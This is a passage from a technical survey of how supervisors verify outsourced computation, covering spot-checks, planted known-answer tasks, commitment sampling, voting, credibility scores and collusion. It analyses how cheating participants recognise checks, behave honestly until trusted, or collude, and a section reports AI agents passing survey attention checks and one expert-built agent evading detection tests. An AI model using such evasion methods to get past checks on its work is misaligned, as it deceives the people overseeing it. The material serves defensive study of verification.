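If half of the results are honest and guesses never succeed, each sample halves the chance of escape, and 14 samples bring it below 1 in 10,000. If the answers are "yes" or "no" and a guess is right half the time, each sample leaves three-quarters of the chance, and the supervisor needs 33. The same limit of 1 in 10,000 requires many more samples against participants who skip less:

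| Honest share r | Samples needed, g = 0 | Samples needed, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,838 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the task. Fourteen samples work as well for a billion results as for a thousand, so checking a large task takes very little computation compared with the task itself.

Predictable answers, like the "no" of the simplified SETI@home task, are a much bigger problem. If "no" is correct 99.9% of the time, a participant who always gives that answer has r = 0 and g = 0.999. The supervisor would need more than 9,200 samples to reach the same limit. Known-answer tasks whose answer is "yes" are a better test here, if the supervisor has any.

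Some systems accept a much higher chance that cheating escapes detection. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* describes an online protocol that uses Merkle proofs and random samples in the same way to check solutions that participants compute in bulk. In its example, a participant who pads a submission with 50% fakes has an 87.5% chance of failing at least one of three samples. By the same formula, a participant with 10% fakes would escape 73% of the time. TIG relies on a penalty and the loss of a caught participant's honest work to deter cheating.

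Murugesan and Du also mention a version of the commitment scheme in which the supervisor does not have to reply with a list of samples. One way to do this is to calculate the sample positions from the root R. But then a participant can see the samples before submitting anything and, if any fall on made-up results, change one made-up value and recompute the root to get a new set. With half the work skipped and 14 samples, this succeeds after about 16,000 attempts on average, which takes an ordinary computer very little time. With 64 samples, it would take about 18 billion billion attempts.

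Goodrich (2009), in *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations*, objects that sampling places a significant burden on the supervisor, who has to redo some of every participant's work. The burden depends on how many pieces each participant's work divides into. It is negligible in the docking example, but if a participant's share consists of 50 long simulations, checking 33 of them means redoing two-thirds of the work. Goodrich's preference for having participants check one another makes more sense in that case.

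### From a target error rate to a checking rate

For a batch of separate tasks, a supervisor can choose the checking rate as follows.

1. Set the acceptable error rate, ε. Sarmenta gives the example of image rendering, where nobody notices a few scattered wrong pixels, so 1% may be good enough. If a single error would spoil the whole job, divide the acceptable risk of failure by the number of tasks.
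2. Choose a pessimistic value for f, the share of saboteurs. The guarantee does not hold if the true share is higher.
3. Work out how many tasks a participant completes before its results become final. If bans are effective, this is n, its share of the batch. If participants can easily rejoin, it is l, the smallest number of tasks after which a saboteur can leave and still have its results accepted.
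4. Solve the bound for q. With effective bans, q = f/((1 − f)·n·e·ε). Without them, q = f/(lε).
5. If q is greater than 0.5, choose another method or increase n or l. At that rate, the supervisor is handing out more than two tasks for every real one, and it could give every task to two participants for less.

For a target error rate of 1% with f = 0.1 and n = 50, a checking rate of about 8% is enough if bans are effective. If saboteurs can rejoin after 50 tasks, the required rate rises to 20%. If they can rejoin after ten, the formula gives 100%, so no real work would get done.

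Spot-checks alone are impractical for achieving very low error rates. A target of 1 in 100,000 with f = 0.1 and q = 0.1 would require each participant to complete about 41,000 tasks before the supervisor accepted any of them. To address this, Sarmenta combined spot-checks with repeated tasks using credibility scores.

The supervisor usually has to guess f, which makes it the weakest input to this procedure. Staab proposes a method that doesn't need f. The supervisor mixes known-answer tasks with real ones and initially assumes that every possible number of wrong answers is equally likely. If a participant gets ten out of ten known-answer tasks right, there is a 91% chance that at most two of its ten real answers are wrong.

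Staab also weighs the cost of checks against the loss from misjudging a participant. Suppose there are ten real tasks, each check costs one unit, and the supervisor loses a fixed amount for every wrong answer by which its estimate is off. The best number of checks is four if that loss is five units, and eight if it is ten. If the loss is only one unit, checking isn't worth the cost. These figures depend on the starting assumption, which is very pessimistic about ordinary volunteers.

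### A single wrong result

All of these methods limit the share of wrong results because a participant who cheats often will eventually fail a check, but they probably won't catch someone who cheats only once. At a checking rate of 10%, one wrong result has a 90% chance of going undetected. Even if half of all the tasks are checks, as in Staab's example with ten of each, the chance is still 50%. In a committed task with a billion results, checking 1,000 samples has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single false result.

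Missing a few false results is harmless if all results matter equally, but dangerous if one matters far more than the rest and the participant knows which. For example, a participant who finds an encryption key and doesn't report it will pass almost any spot-check.

For searches of this kind, Sarmenta recommends that if every participant reports nothing, the supervisor should reassign the whole batch at random and repeat this until somebody reports the key. If a fraction f of the participants would conceal it, the expected number of passes is 1/(1 − f), which is about 1.1 for f = 0.1 and 2 for f = 0.5. This does not work for a long simulation, because the supervisor cannot recognise the right answer.

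## Keeping checks hidden, and what is lost when they are recognised

Sarmenta's error bounds and the coverage constants for ringers both depend on participants being unable to tell a check from real work. A participant who can tell them apart could do the checks properly, make up everything else and still look honest.

### What a planted input needs

When Szajda and colleagues adapted ringers to other kinds of task in 2003, they listed five conditions that the planted inputs should meet:

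- The supervisor knows the correct result for each of them.
- Participants cannot distinguish them from other inputs, however many tasks they complete.
- Participants do not know how many there are. Otherwise they could stop at the last one, as with basic ringers.
- A known proportion of them produce results that the participant has to report.
- Planting them is no harder than giving every task to two participants.

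They add that planting the same inputs in many tasks would be useful, though not essential, because the supervisor would then have fewer results to prepare.

These conditions are hard to meet together, because an input is well hidden only if its result is worth reporting. Suppose the job is a travelling-salesman search, which looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The supervisor could plant a few tours of length 100 and tell participants to report any tour of that length. But a participant who keeps finding shorter tours will realise that nobody needs one of length 100, and can then return the planted tours and withhold the better ones.

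To plant tours that are really short, the supervisor first has to find some. It could use a fast approximate method, but participants can run the same method and see which tours it produces. Or it could do a large part of the search itself, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing.

How hard it is to give every share its own ringers can depend on small details of the job. In the DES key search, this is easy for a supervisor who knows the original message, and one participant's ringers are then no help to another. It is harder for a supervisor who has only the encrypted text, who must find wrong keys that happen to produce readable text.

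A rough calculation shows how much harder this is. DES works on blocks of eight characters. If "readable" means only lower-case letters and spaces, about one wrong key in 65 million turns a block into readable text. Finding ten such keys in a share would take about 650 million trial decryptions, or 61% of the work of searching the share. For a 16-character message, only about 17 wrong keys in the key space would produce readable text, so almost none of the 67 million shares could contain a ringer.

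### Ringers from a first wave of tasks

For optimisation problems such as the travelling-salesman search, Szajda and colleagues let the participants find the ringers. The supervisor sends a small proportion of the tasks to two randomly chosen participants each and compares their answers. It discards answers that do not match and investigates the two participants who sent them. The best of the remaining results become ringers for all the other tasks.

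A small first wave is enough. If it contains 2% of the tasks, it will almost certainly produce at least 100 of the 10,000 best results in the whole search, since the expected number is 200. This adds about 2% to the computing, compared with 100% for duplicating every task. The main drawback is delay, because the second wave cannot start until the first has finished. A job whose tasks all take equally long therefore needs at least twice the time. A supervisor with several jobs can overlap them and lose little total output.

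The supervisor must then tell participants which tours to report, without revealing the ringers. Suppose the first wave found five good tours, with lengths of 100, 103, 104, 107 and 110. Szajda and colleagues compare three kinds of instruction, which for these tours would read:

- *Report any tour of length 100, 103, 104, 107 or 110, and any tour shorter than 100.* This gives the ringers away, because the list of lengths makes sense only if somebody already knows those tours.
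- *Report the ten best tours you find.* This hides the ringers, but a share with many short tours of its own may push some of them off the list. The supervisor then can't tell whether the participant skipped a missing ringer or found ten better tours.
- *Report every tour shorter than 111.* This hides the ringers and guarantees that an honest report includes them all. The drawback is that participants may send back a lot of unwanted tours, so the supervisor has to choose the cutoff carefully.

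Szajda and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that the scheme resists collusion because even a fairly small set of ringers can be combined in very many ways. Suppose the supervisor has 100 ringers and plants ten at random in each task. An ordinary tour belongs to only one share, so a tour that appears in two tasks must be a ringer. By its 21st task, a participant that has kept its old reports will have seen about 88% of the new task's ringers before. After 50 tasks, it has about a 95% chance of having seen all ten in the next one, and could then return them without evaluating any tours. Reusing ringers saves work, but it conflicts with the condition that they stay hidden however many tasks a participant completes.

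The same problem affects their method for Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeating a random experiment many times. For example, the area of an irregular region inside a square can be estimated from the share of random points that land in it. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from a given starting value, or seed. The supervisor runs part of the simulation with one seed and keeps the result. It then sends each participant a list of, say, 50 seeds that includes this one, and asks for a separate estimate for each seed.

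The supervisor does only a fiftieth of a task's work. A plausible guess will not pass, because the known seed has one exact result, provided the generator behaves identically on every machine. But a single known seed is likely to detect only large omissions. A participant who skips ten of the 50 seeds still has an 80% chance of passing. And if every list contains the same known seed, two participants can find it by comparing lists. The supervisor can prepare more known seeds, but each adds another fiftieth of a task's work.

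### The cost of recognition

The damage depends on the recognition rate, ρ, which is the share of checks that a participant identifies as checks, and on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real tasks it mistakes for checks. The figures that follow are a worked example, not measurements of real participants.

Suppose a participant computes only the tasks it believes are checks and makes up answers to the rest, and the made-up answers are never right. It then passes a check only if it recognises the check. If it recognises each check independently with probability ρ, it survives K checks with probability ρᴷ.

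| Recognition rate ρ | Survives 20 checks | Survives 100 checks | Checks needed to cut survival to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 4,603 |

Fairly good recognition is therefore not enough to protect a cheating participant who faces many checks and is banned after one failure. A cheater who recognises 90% of checks (ρ = 0.9) still has an 88% chance of being caught over 20 checks. But each time the share of checks the cheater fails to recognise falls tenfold, the supervisor needs about ten times as many checks to keep the same chance of catching them.

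Each false alarm makes the participant do a real task properly because it mistakes the task for a check. With a recognition rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it passes 90% of the checks on average while doing only 10% of the real work. If one task in ten is a check, it does 18% of all the tasks it receives. A supervisor who used the score on the checks to estimate the quality of the real work would expect 90% of the real results to be right, but only 10% would be.

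Recognition also weakens Sarmenta's bounds. Recognised checks have no effect, so if saboteurs recognise a fraction ρ of the checks, a checking rate of q works like a rate of q(1 − ρ). In the earlier example, with 10% saboteurs, a checking rate of 10% and 50 tasks per participant, the worst-case error rate was about 0.8%. If the saboteurs recognise 90% of the checks and never mistake an ordinary task for a check, it rises to 6.3%, compared with 10% without checks. To restore the original protection, the supervisor would have to make every task a check.

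Even these figures may be too favourable to the supervisor, because they assume that a participant's chance of recognising each check is independent of the others. Checks made in the same way tend to share a flaw, such as an unusual format or a known seed. If a participant has a 90% chance of discovering a flaw that all the checks share, it has at least a 90% chance of cheating undetected, whether there are 20 checks or 2,000. The supervisor gains more from making checks in several different ways than from making more of the same kind.

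### Assuming that checks are imperfect

*Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing* (Watanabe and Fukushi, 2010) objects that spot-checking methods assume participants never recognise the checks, although generating unrecognisable checks is "still an open problem". *Sabotage-Tolerant High-Performance Volunteer Computing Based on Credibility* (Watanabe, 2011) explains that a supervisor needs many different tasks with known correct answers, and that preparing them takes too many reliable machines or too much computing time to be practical. A saboteur who recognises the checks may answer only those correctly.

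In their alternative, "imperfect checking", the supervisor includes the probability that a check is accurate when it calculates a participant's credibility (the estimated probability that the participant's results are correct), so it no longer treats a passed check as fully reliable.

A calculation separate from their own formula shows why this correction matters. Suppose 10% of participants are saboteurs of the kind described above, and one participant has passed 20 checks. If saboteurs never recognise a check, this participant must be honest. If saboteurs recognise 90% of checks, the probability that the participant is honest is 98.7%. If they recognise 99%, it is 91.7%, barely more than the 90% the supervisor assumed before any checks.

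The correction makes the supervisor's estimate more realistic but doesn't catch any more cheats. A supervisor who relies on planted tasks also has to guess how often participants recognise them, because a cheat who recognises one returns the same answer as an honest participant.

Watanabe and Fukushi therefore also use "check-by-voting", which needs no planted tasks. *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* (Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues, 2012) describes a supervisor who gives a real task to several participants. Those who return the majority answer pass a check, while the supervisor bans the others and discards their earlier results. Each check passed raises a participant's credibility, and eventually the supervisor accepts their results without comparing them with anyone else's. With a target error rate of 5%, and assuming that at most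 35% of participants are saboteurs, the paper's formula gives a participant a credibility above 95% after five votes with the majority.

Participants cannot pick out the checks when any real task may serve as one. But this method depends on the majority being right, so saboteurs who agree on a wrong answer can gain credibility and get honest participants banned.

### Honest participants who sometimes err

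A rule that bans a participant after one failed check is too strict if honest participants also make mistakes. Staab's method of mixing known-answer tasks with real ones allows for this. The supervisor decides how many wrong answers to real tasks it can tolerate, and how sure it wants to be that the number is no higher. From these, it calculates how many failed checks to accept.

Suppose a batch contains ten known-answer tasks and ten real ones, and the supervisor wants to be at least 80% sure that no more than three real answers are wrong. If it initially considers every number of wrong answers equally likely, it can be 87% sure of this after one failed check, so it can accept the batch. After two failed checks, the probability falls to 73%, so it rejects the batch.

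Allowing one failure instead of none cuts the share of batches rejected from 40% to 9% for a participant who gets 5% of its answers wrong by accident. It also helps cheats: a participant who returns three wrong answers among the 20, without knowing which tasks are checks, passes 50% of the time instead of 10.5%. For a participant who recognises checks, at ρ = 0.9, the chance of surviving 20 checks rises from 12% to 39% if the supervisor allows one failure, and to 68% if it allows two.

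If an honest machine's errors occur independently, its answers to the checks help the supervisor judge its other answers in the same batch only by improving the supervisor's estimate of its error rate. If the supervisor already knows that rate, the checks give no information about the other answers.

Staab also considers supervisors that reuse known-answer tasks. A participant who answers a whole batch correctly knows that the supervisor will accept it. If one of those tasks appears again, it must be a check, since the supervisor already has the answer. Participants can also find such repeats by sharing their records.

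Two rules prevent participants from identifying the checks by comparing batches. If the supervisor rejects a batch and sends out the real tasks again, it should include the same checks as before. If the real tasks are new, it should use checks that it has never used. Any two batches are then either identical or have nothing in common, so comparing them reveals nothing.

The drawback is that each known answer can be used with only one set of real tasks, so a supervisor with 1,000 batches and ten checks in each needs 10,000 known answers. Staab suggests computing them on trusted machines or taking accepted answers from earlier real tasks. Reusing accepted answers takes less computation, but some of them may be wrong, and whoever did the task the first time may recognise it.

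Checks are much easier to design if nobody is trying to beat them. Staab used checks in a system where several programs look for attacks in network traffic. Each scores the traffic differently, and their accuracy changes over time. The supervisor mixes in samples of known attacks and known harmless traffic, and selects the program that currently scores them most accurately. Because the supervisor controls the programs, the samples must represent the real traffic well but do not need to deceive anyone.

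### Gold questions and attention checks

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people to do small tasks such as labelling pictures. Requesters often check the work by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can work out which questions are likely to be gold, because requesters have only a limited number and reuse them. Staab had described the same danger in reusing checks on computers.

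Workers can still learn from checks they recognise. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes experiments in which workers marked objects in pictures and received feedback on openly shown gold questions. This worked better than several alternatives, including paying workers according to their effort. Visible checks help people who are unsure how much care a task needs, but they give little evidence about what a worker does when no check is visible.

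Survey researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" for a particular item, which a person skimming the questions will probably miss. These checks were a reasonable test of carelessness among people, but AI respondents now pass them almost every time. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that even agents built on three small models that ran on a single machine passed the embedded attention checks in every run.

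An AI respondent can pass an attention check without recognising it as a check, because it follows the instruction as it would any other, with almost no effort. The check fails because it tests whether the respondent read the question, while the researcher wants to know whether a person answered it. A known-answer task has the same weakness if a participant can answer it correctly without doing the kind of work the supervisor is paying for.

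Suspected AI use is already common on some platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. The share of suspected users ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used AI.

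Other tests can still identify many AI respondents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five of the tests, used together, flagged every commercial agent that had only simple instructions, but just 2.4% of the people. Some of the other tests flagged almost no agents, and some flagged too many people to be useful. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests.

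They also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the tests were. They never caught the agent whose designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people 8.2 minutes, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

Recognising a check therefore costs money, so a check can work even if a determined participant could defeat it. Someone who wants to make money from surveys would not spend six dollars to earn one, although a saboteur might. The cost may also fall as AI improves. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones, so that nobody can prepare for them.

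### Choosing the checks after the work

A supervisor can sample from the real work instead of making disguised checks. The participant first commits to its results, for example with a Merkle tree, and the supervisor then picks some of them at random to check. While working, the participant cannot tell which results will be checked, because the supervisor has not picked them yet.

Sampling makes the two rates equal, because whatever rule the participant uses to decide which tasks to do properly, it will on average have done the same share of the sampled tasks as of all the others. A participant that recognises 90% of planted checks can do 10% of the real work and still have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 checks. With 20 random samples, it would have to do 90% of the real work to have the same chance. If it did only 10%, its chance would be one in 10²⁰. These figures assume, as before,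 that its made-up answers are never right.

The commitment can also cover the steps of a computation. Szajda and colleagues describe a proposal by Vigna for programs that run on somebody else's machine. The machine keeps a record of each program's execution and returns only a hash of it. To check a run, the supervisor asks for the full record, runs the program again and compares the two. The machine's owner cannot know in advance which runs the supervisor will check, but the supervisor has to repeat each run it checks, and the records can be huge.

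Sampling requires a supervisor that can judge any piece of work in the sample. Known-answer tasks require less, because the supervisor can choose questions whose answers it has, even if it could not answer most of the real ones. In molecular docking, the supervisor can check a sampled result by recomputing its score. But Staab points out that verification is often too expensive or needs knowledge that the supervisor lacks, and gives the example of a music file labelled as Bach's St John Passion. Without human help, a computer generally has no information about how the piece should sound, so selecting the file at random does not help it check the label.

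A supervisor who judges imperfectly will also accuse some honest participants. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct results, an honest participant has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of 20 samples. Allowing one failure reduces the chance of accusing an honest participant to 6%. But a participant who made up 5% of its results would then pass about 59% of the time instead of 24%, even if the supervisor recognised every made-up result.

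## Repeating tasks and comparing the answers

A supervisor that cannot judge a result can ask another participant to do the same task, then compare the two answers. This works even if the supervisor has no known answers to plant. But it uses a lot of computing time, and agreement is good evidence only if the participants have not made the same mistake or copied each other.

### The error rate of a vote

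Under replication with a quorum of m, the supervisor hands out copies of a task until m of the returned answers match. In BOINC, as Anderson describes it, the server first sends a task to two unrelated computers and accepts their outputs if they agree. If they don't, it sends out a third copy and keeps sending more until enough outputs match or it reaches the task's copy limit.

Sarmenta worked out how often such a vote accepts a wrong answer. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability f, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers to a task are identical, which is the worst case for the supervisor. With a quorum of two, three answers always settle the vote. The wrong answer wins if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

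3f²(1 − f) + f³.

If 10% of answers are wrong, this comes to 2.8%. For larger quorums, the error rate is approximately (cf)ᵐ, where c is about 1.7 for a quorum of two and rises towards 4 for very large ones. The exact formula gives these error rates:

| Share of wrong answers, f | Quorum of 2 | Quorum of 3 | Quorum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
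| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

Requiring one more matching answer cuts the error rate about thirtyfold when 1% of answers are wrong, but by less than half when 20% are wrong. At 20%, a quorum of six still accepts a wrong answer 1.2% of the time.

Voting is therefore much better at removing occasional faults than at resisting a large group of saboteurs. A quorum of two would reduce the 0.2% error rate that Kondo and colleagues measured to about 1.2 in 100,000, close to the rate their example of 1,000 interdependent tasks required. The actual rate would probably be lower, because two faulty machines rarely produce the same wrong number.

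Voting requires about m/(1 − f) copies of every task, so it always requires at least two. A supervisor who only wants to reduce an error rate from 1% to 0.5% still has to have all the work done twice. Sarmenta considers voting practical only if no more than about 1% of answers are wrong and the supervisor either has spare machines or can accept a job that takes at least twice as long.

### Deciding whether two answers match

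Two machines can run the same task correctly and return different numbers, because processors and mathematical libraries round the last digits differently and the differences accumulate over a long calculation. A server that accepted only identical files would reject many correct results.

One solution is to accept answers that differ slightly. Korpela and colleagues explain that SETI@home treated two reports of a signal as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz of each other and values such as power differed by at most 1%. In BOINC, each project can write its own comparison program with tolerances suited to its data.

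Tolerances work only if small differences between results stay small. In many physical simulations, these differences grow until two correct runs have little in common. For such programs, BOINC sorts computers into classes whose members produce identical results. After sending one copy of a task to a machine, the server sends the other copies only to machines in the same class. Anderson describes a coarse classification by operating system and processor manufacturer, and a finer one that also uses the processor model. A project can also require all copies of a task to use the same version of the program, since the versions for ordinary processors and graphics processors may give valid results that can't be compared.

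Both solutions weaken the check a little. A wide tolerance makes it easier for a guess to pass, and similar machines are more likely to share a defect and return the same wrong answer.

Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem altogether. Anderson cites work showing that FORTRAN programs can produce identical output on all the major types of computer with carefully chosen compilers and libraries.

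### Fewer copies for machines with a good record

Most volunteered computers almost always return correct results, so duplicating all their work is wasteful. BOINC's "adaptive replication" reduces the waste by keeping a record for each machine.

The server counts how many consecutive results from a machine have matched those of other machines. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that machine's tasks, and the proportion falls towards zero as the count rises. It keeps a separate count for each version of the program, because a computer may be reliable with its main processor but not with its graphics processor.

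SETI@home adopted a version of this. Full replication had halved the project's effective computing power, and Korpela and colleagues report that the new method reduced the loss to a few percent. The server still occasionally sent trusted computers a duplicated task. If a result did not match or contained impossible values, the computer lost its trusted status until it had again returned a number of valid results.

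The occasional duplicates matter because, as Kondo and colleagues found, machines with no record of errors can suddenly start making them. Without the duplicates, the server would not detect errors from a trusted machine that had begun to overheat.

### Turning a record into a probability

BOINC's threshold is a rule of thumb. Sarmenta had earlier proposed a more precise method, which estimates the probability that each result is correct, called its credibility. If the supervisor accepts only results with a credibility of at least 99.9%, and the estimates are sound, on average at most one in 1,000 accepted results will be wrong.

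The calculation starts with the participant. The supervisor assumes that at most a fraction f of participants are saboteurs, so a newcomer has a credibility of 1 − f. After the participant has passed k spot-checks, its credibility is

1 − f/((1 − f)·k·e)

if the supervisor can enforce bans, where e is again about 2.718. This is the earlier bound for spot-checking, with the number of checks passed, k, in place of the expected number, qn. If saboteurs can return under new names, Sarmenta uses the more cautious estimate 1 − f/k. This second formula is not a strict bound. It assumes that a saboteur who has passed k checks cheats about once in k tasks, and Sarmenta's support for it is that it worked in simulations.

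When several participants return the same answer, the supervisor combines their credibilities. It multiplies them together to get the weight for "all of them are right", and multiplies the corresponding probabilities of error to get the weight for "all of them are wrong". The credibility of the answer is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. For f = 0.2 and no effective bans, this gives:

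| Who returned the answer | Credibility |
|---|---|
| One newcomer | 80% |
| One participant with 6 passed checks | 96.7% |
| Two participants with 6 passed checks each | 99.88% |
| One participant with 200 passed checks | 99.9% |
| Five newcomers | 99.9% |

With a threshold of 99.9%, the supervisor accepts a single answer from the participant with 200 passed checks, but would need the same answer from five newcomers. Matching answers from two participants with six passed checks each fall just short of the threshold. The supervisor can then give the task to a third participant, or wait until one of the two has passed more checks, because each passed check also raises the credibility of that participant's earlier answers.

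Disagreement lowers an answer's credibility. Suppose a participant who has passed 125 checks returns one answer and a newcomer returns another. If one of them must be right, the credibility of the first answer falls from 99.84%, just short of the threshold, to about 99.4%.

Combining spot-checks with voting helps most when the target error rate is very low. Suppose f is 0.2, bans are effective and the supervisor can accept only one error in a million. A single participant would have to pass about 92,000 spot-checks before the supervisor could accept its answers without a second opinion. But two participants that have each passed about 92 spot-checks have a credibility of 99.9% each, and when they agree, the chance that both are wrong is about one in a million.

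Sarmenta tested the credibility method in a simulation with 200 participants and ten batches of 10,000 tasks, repeated 100 times for each setting. With 20% saboteurs and a target of one error in a million, the job took about three times as long as it would with no protection. Sarmenta extrapolated from theory that plain voting would have made it take more than 32 times as long, because the voting formula requires a quorum of 26, and with a fifth of the answers wrong, it takes about 32.5 copies to collect 26 correct ones.

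In a variation, the supervisor used the votes as spot-checks instead of running separate ones. The slowdown was a little over 2.5, even without bans. For less demanding targets, it could fall below two, which is impossible with plain voting.

### Behaving well until trusted

These simulated saboteurs cheated at a constant rate from the start. A cleverer saboteur would work honestly until the supervisor trusted it, and then begin to cheat. Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues (2013) call this a delayed attack in *Optimal Spot-Checking for Delayed Attack on Desktop Grid Systems*. They report that existing methods, including check-by-voting, do not handle it well because these methods assume that a saboteur's behaviour does not change over time.

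The honest phase can be short. In the earlier example of check-by-voting, the supervisor accepted a participant's answers without comparing them with others once the participant had voted with the majority five times. After that, voting cannot catch a wrong answer unless the supervisor compares it with another.

Their remedy is to add spot-checks that continue no matter how good a participant's record is. More checks lower the error rate but leave less time for real work, so they derive a formula for the lowest checking rate that meets a given error target. The supervisor can use it without knowing how long saboteurs behave honestly or how often they cheat afterwards. In simulations, the formula's rate was close to the best possible.

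A constant checking rate keeps the earlier limit on sabotage in force. If one failed check leads the supervisor to discard all of a saboteur's results, then at a checking rate of q the saboteur can get at most about 1/(qe) wrong results accepted on average, no matter how much honest work came before. That is about 7 at a checking rate of 5%, but about 370 at 0.1%. A system whose checking rate falls towards zero as a worker's record grows has no such limit, so it should set a minimum rate.

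If the added checks are planted tasks, they bring back an old difficulty, since check-by-voting was attractive partly because it needed no planted tasks. The supervisor can avoid this by duplicating a random selection of a trusted participant's real tasks, as SETI@home did. Sarmenta also suggested in 2001 that the supervisor could give less credibility to results from later in a batch, when a saboteur has more reason to think it is trusted.

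### Wrong answers that agree

Comparing answers does not stop a cheat who receives every copy of a task. Szajda, Lawson and Owen show in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* that if the supervisor sends out two copies of each of N tasks, someone who controls a fraction 1/√N of the participants can expect to receive both copies of at least one task. For a million tasks, that is one participant in 1,000. SETI@home registered more than 5,000 new user names on some days, so a determined person could probably have obtained enough accounts without standing out.

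Waiting for the first answer before sending out the second copy doubles the time the job takes, and the same person may still receive both copies.

Watanabe and colleagues simulated how colluding saboteurs affect different kinds of voting. They modelled 100 participants who each did up to one task per time step for 100 steps, enough to complete 10,000 tasks if none were repeated. Up to 35% of the participants were saboteurs. Each time a saboteur cheated, it returned either a wrong answer the saboteurs had agreed on or a random wrong answer of its own. The researchers varied how often it did each.

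One study compared two methods, each with a target error rate of 5%. In two-match voting, the supervisor accepted the first answer that two participants returned. In check-by-voting, the supervisor also used credibility, blacklisting and backtracking.

When 35% of workers were saboteurs who always cheated, two-match voting missed the target once the saboteurs coordinated more than about 40% of their wrong answers. If they coordinated every wrong answer, Sarmenta's formula implies that about 28% of accepted results would be wrong. Check-by-voting kept the error rate below 5% at every level of coordination and completed more than 6,000 tasks, while two-match voting completed between 2,500 and 3,200. Check-by-voting also met a stricter target of 1%, completing about 5,800 tasks.

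This happens because a group with 35% of the participants loses more votes than it wins, even though saboteurs who win a vote gain credibility and can get honest participants banned. Suppose saboteurs A and B outvote the honest participant C on one task, but A loses to two honest participants on another. The supervisor then discards everything A has returned and recounts the earlier votes. B and C are now tied on the first task, and the next copy is more likely to go to an honest participant than to a saboteur. Each saboteur the supervisor removes makes it harder for the others to win.

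The same process would work against the supervisor if the coordinated wrong answers were in the majority. Even when they are not, the worst case is hard to predict. In the simulations, the error rate peaked when saboteurs cheated on 20% of their tasks and again when they cheated on all of them. Watanabe and colleagues suggest some reasons for this but leave the exact conditions for future work.

Canon, Jeannot and Weissman, in *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids*, define collusion more broadly, to include any group of participants that returns the same wrong answers. A virus or a faulty unofficial program can cause this without any conspiracy, and so can weaknesses shared by AI models.

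They simulated 2,000 machines, using records of when real SETI@home computers had been available. The standard method in their comparison sent out four copies of each task, required a quorum of three matching answers and allowed up to ten copies. When a group containing 40% of the machines colluded on every task, about 30% of the accepted results were wrong, close to the 32% that Sarmenta's formula predicts. For a given total number of wrong answers, a large group that colluded occasionally did more damage than a small group that colluded all the time, because a large group is more likely to reach the quorum.

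Their own algorithm looks for groups of machines that tend to agree with one another and assumes that the largest group is honest. When several machines return the same answer, it estimates how likely they are to have colluded and orders more copies of the task if the risk is too high. It sends out only one copy of a task at a time, so a colluding machine must decide whether to cheat before knowing if any partner will receive the same task. If it waits too long to find out, it misses the deadline.

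In 97% of the simulations, less than 1% of accepted results were wrong, and in 89% the algorithm was more accurate than the standard method and used fewer copies. It had more trouble with colluders who rarely cheated, since they are harder to tell from honest machines. It also assumes that each group colludes at a constant rate. Canon and colleagues leave changes in behaviour to future work, so the delayed attack remains a problem here too.

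### Hiding how many copies exist

If every task has exactly two copies, a cheat who holds both knows that nobody can contradict the answer. In *Distributed Computing with Payout*, Golle and Stubblebine remove this certainty by varying the number of copies. Bogus ringers similarly hide how many planted answers there are.

In their scheme, the supervisor sends out one copy of each task, adds a second with probability d, adds a third with probability d if there was a second, and so on. If d is 0.5, half of the tasks have one copy, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and the average is two copies per task.

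Suppose a cheat controls only a small share of the participants and holds j copies of a task. The probability that somebody else holds another copy is

1 − (1 − d)ʲ⁺¹.

At d = 0.5, a cheat with one copy of a task has a 75% chance of being caught. Half of the tasks have only one copy, but they make up just a quarter of the copies handed out. A cheat with two copies is more likely to be caught, because there is an 87.5% chance that a third exists. If the cheat controls 10% of all participants, the risk with one copy falls from 75% to about 70%, since some of the other copies will also go to the cheat.

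The supervisor can set the level of protection by choosing d. A detection probability of 50% requires an average of 1.41 copies per task. Szajda and colleagues point out that the scheme uses fewer copies than sending every task out twice when the required probability is below 75%.

They also found that it wastes copies. A sensible cheat will make up answers only to tasks of which it holds a single copy, because the risk is lowest there, so the extra protection for other tasks achieves nothing. Their "Balanced distribution" provides the required protection with fewer copies in total. Any scheme of this type needs an average of at least 2/(2 − α) copies per task, where α is the required detection probability, which is 1.33 copies for α = 50%.

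In practice, the number of copies of a task must have a maximum, and a cheat who holds that many knows there are no more. The supervisor itself has to check the few tasks that are copied the maximum number of times.

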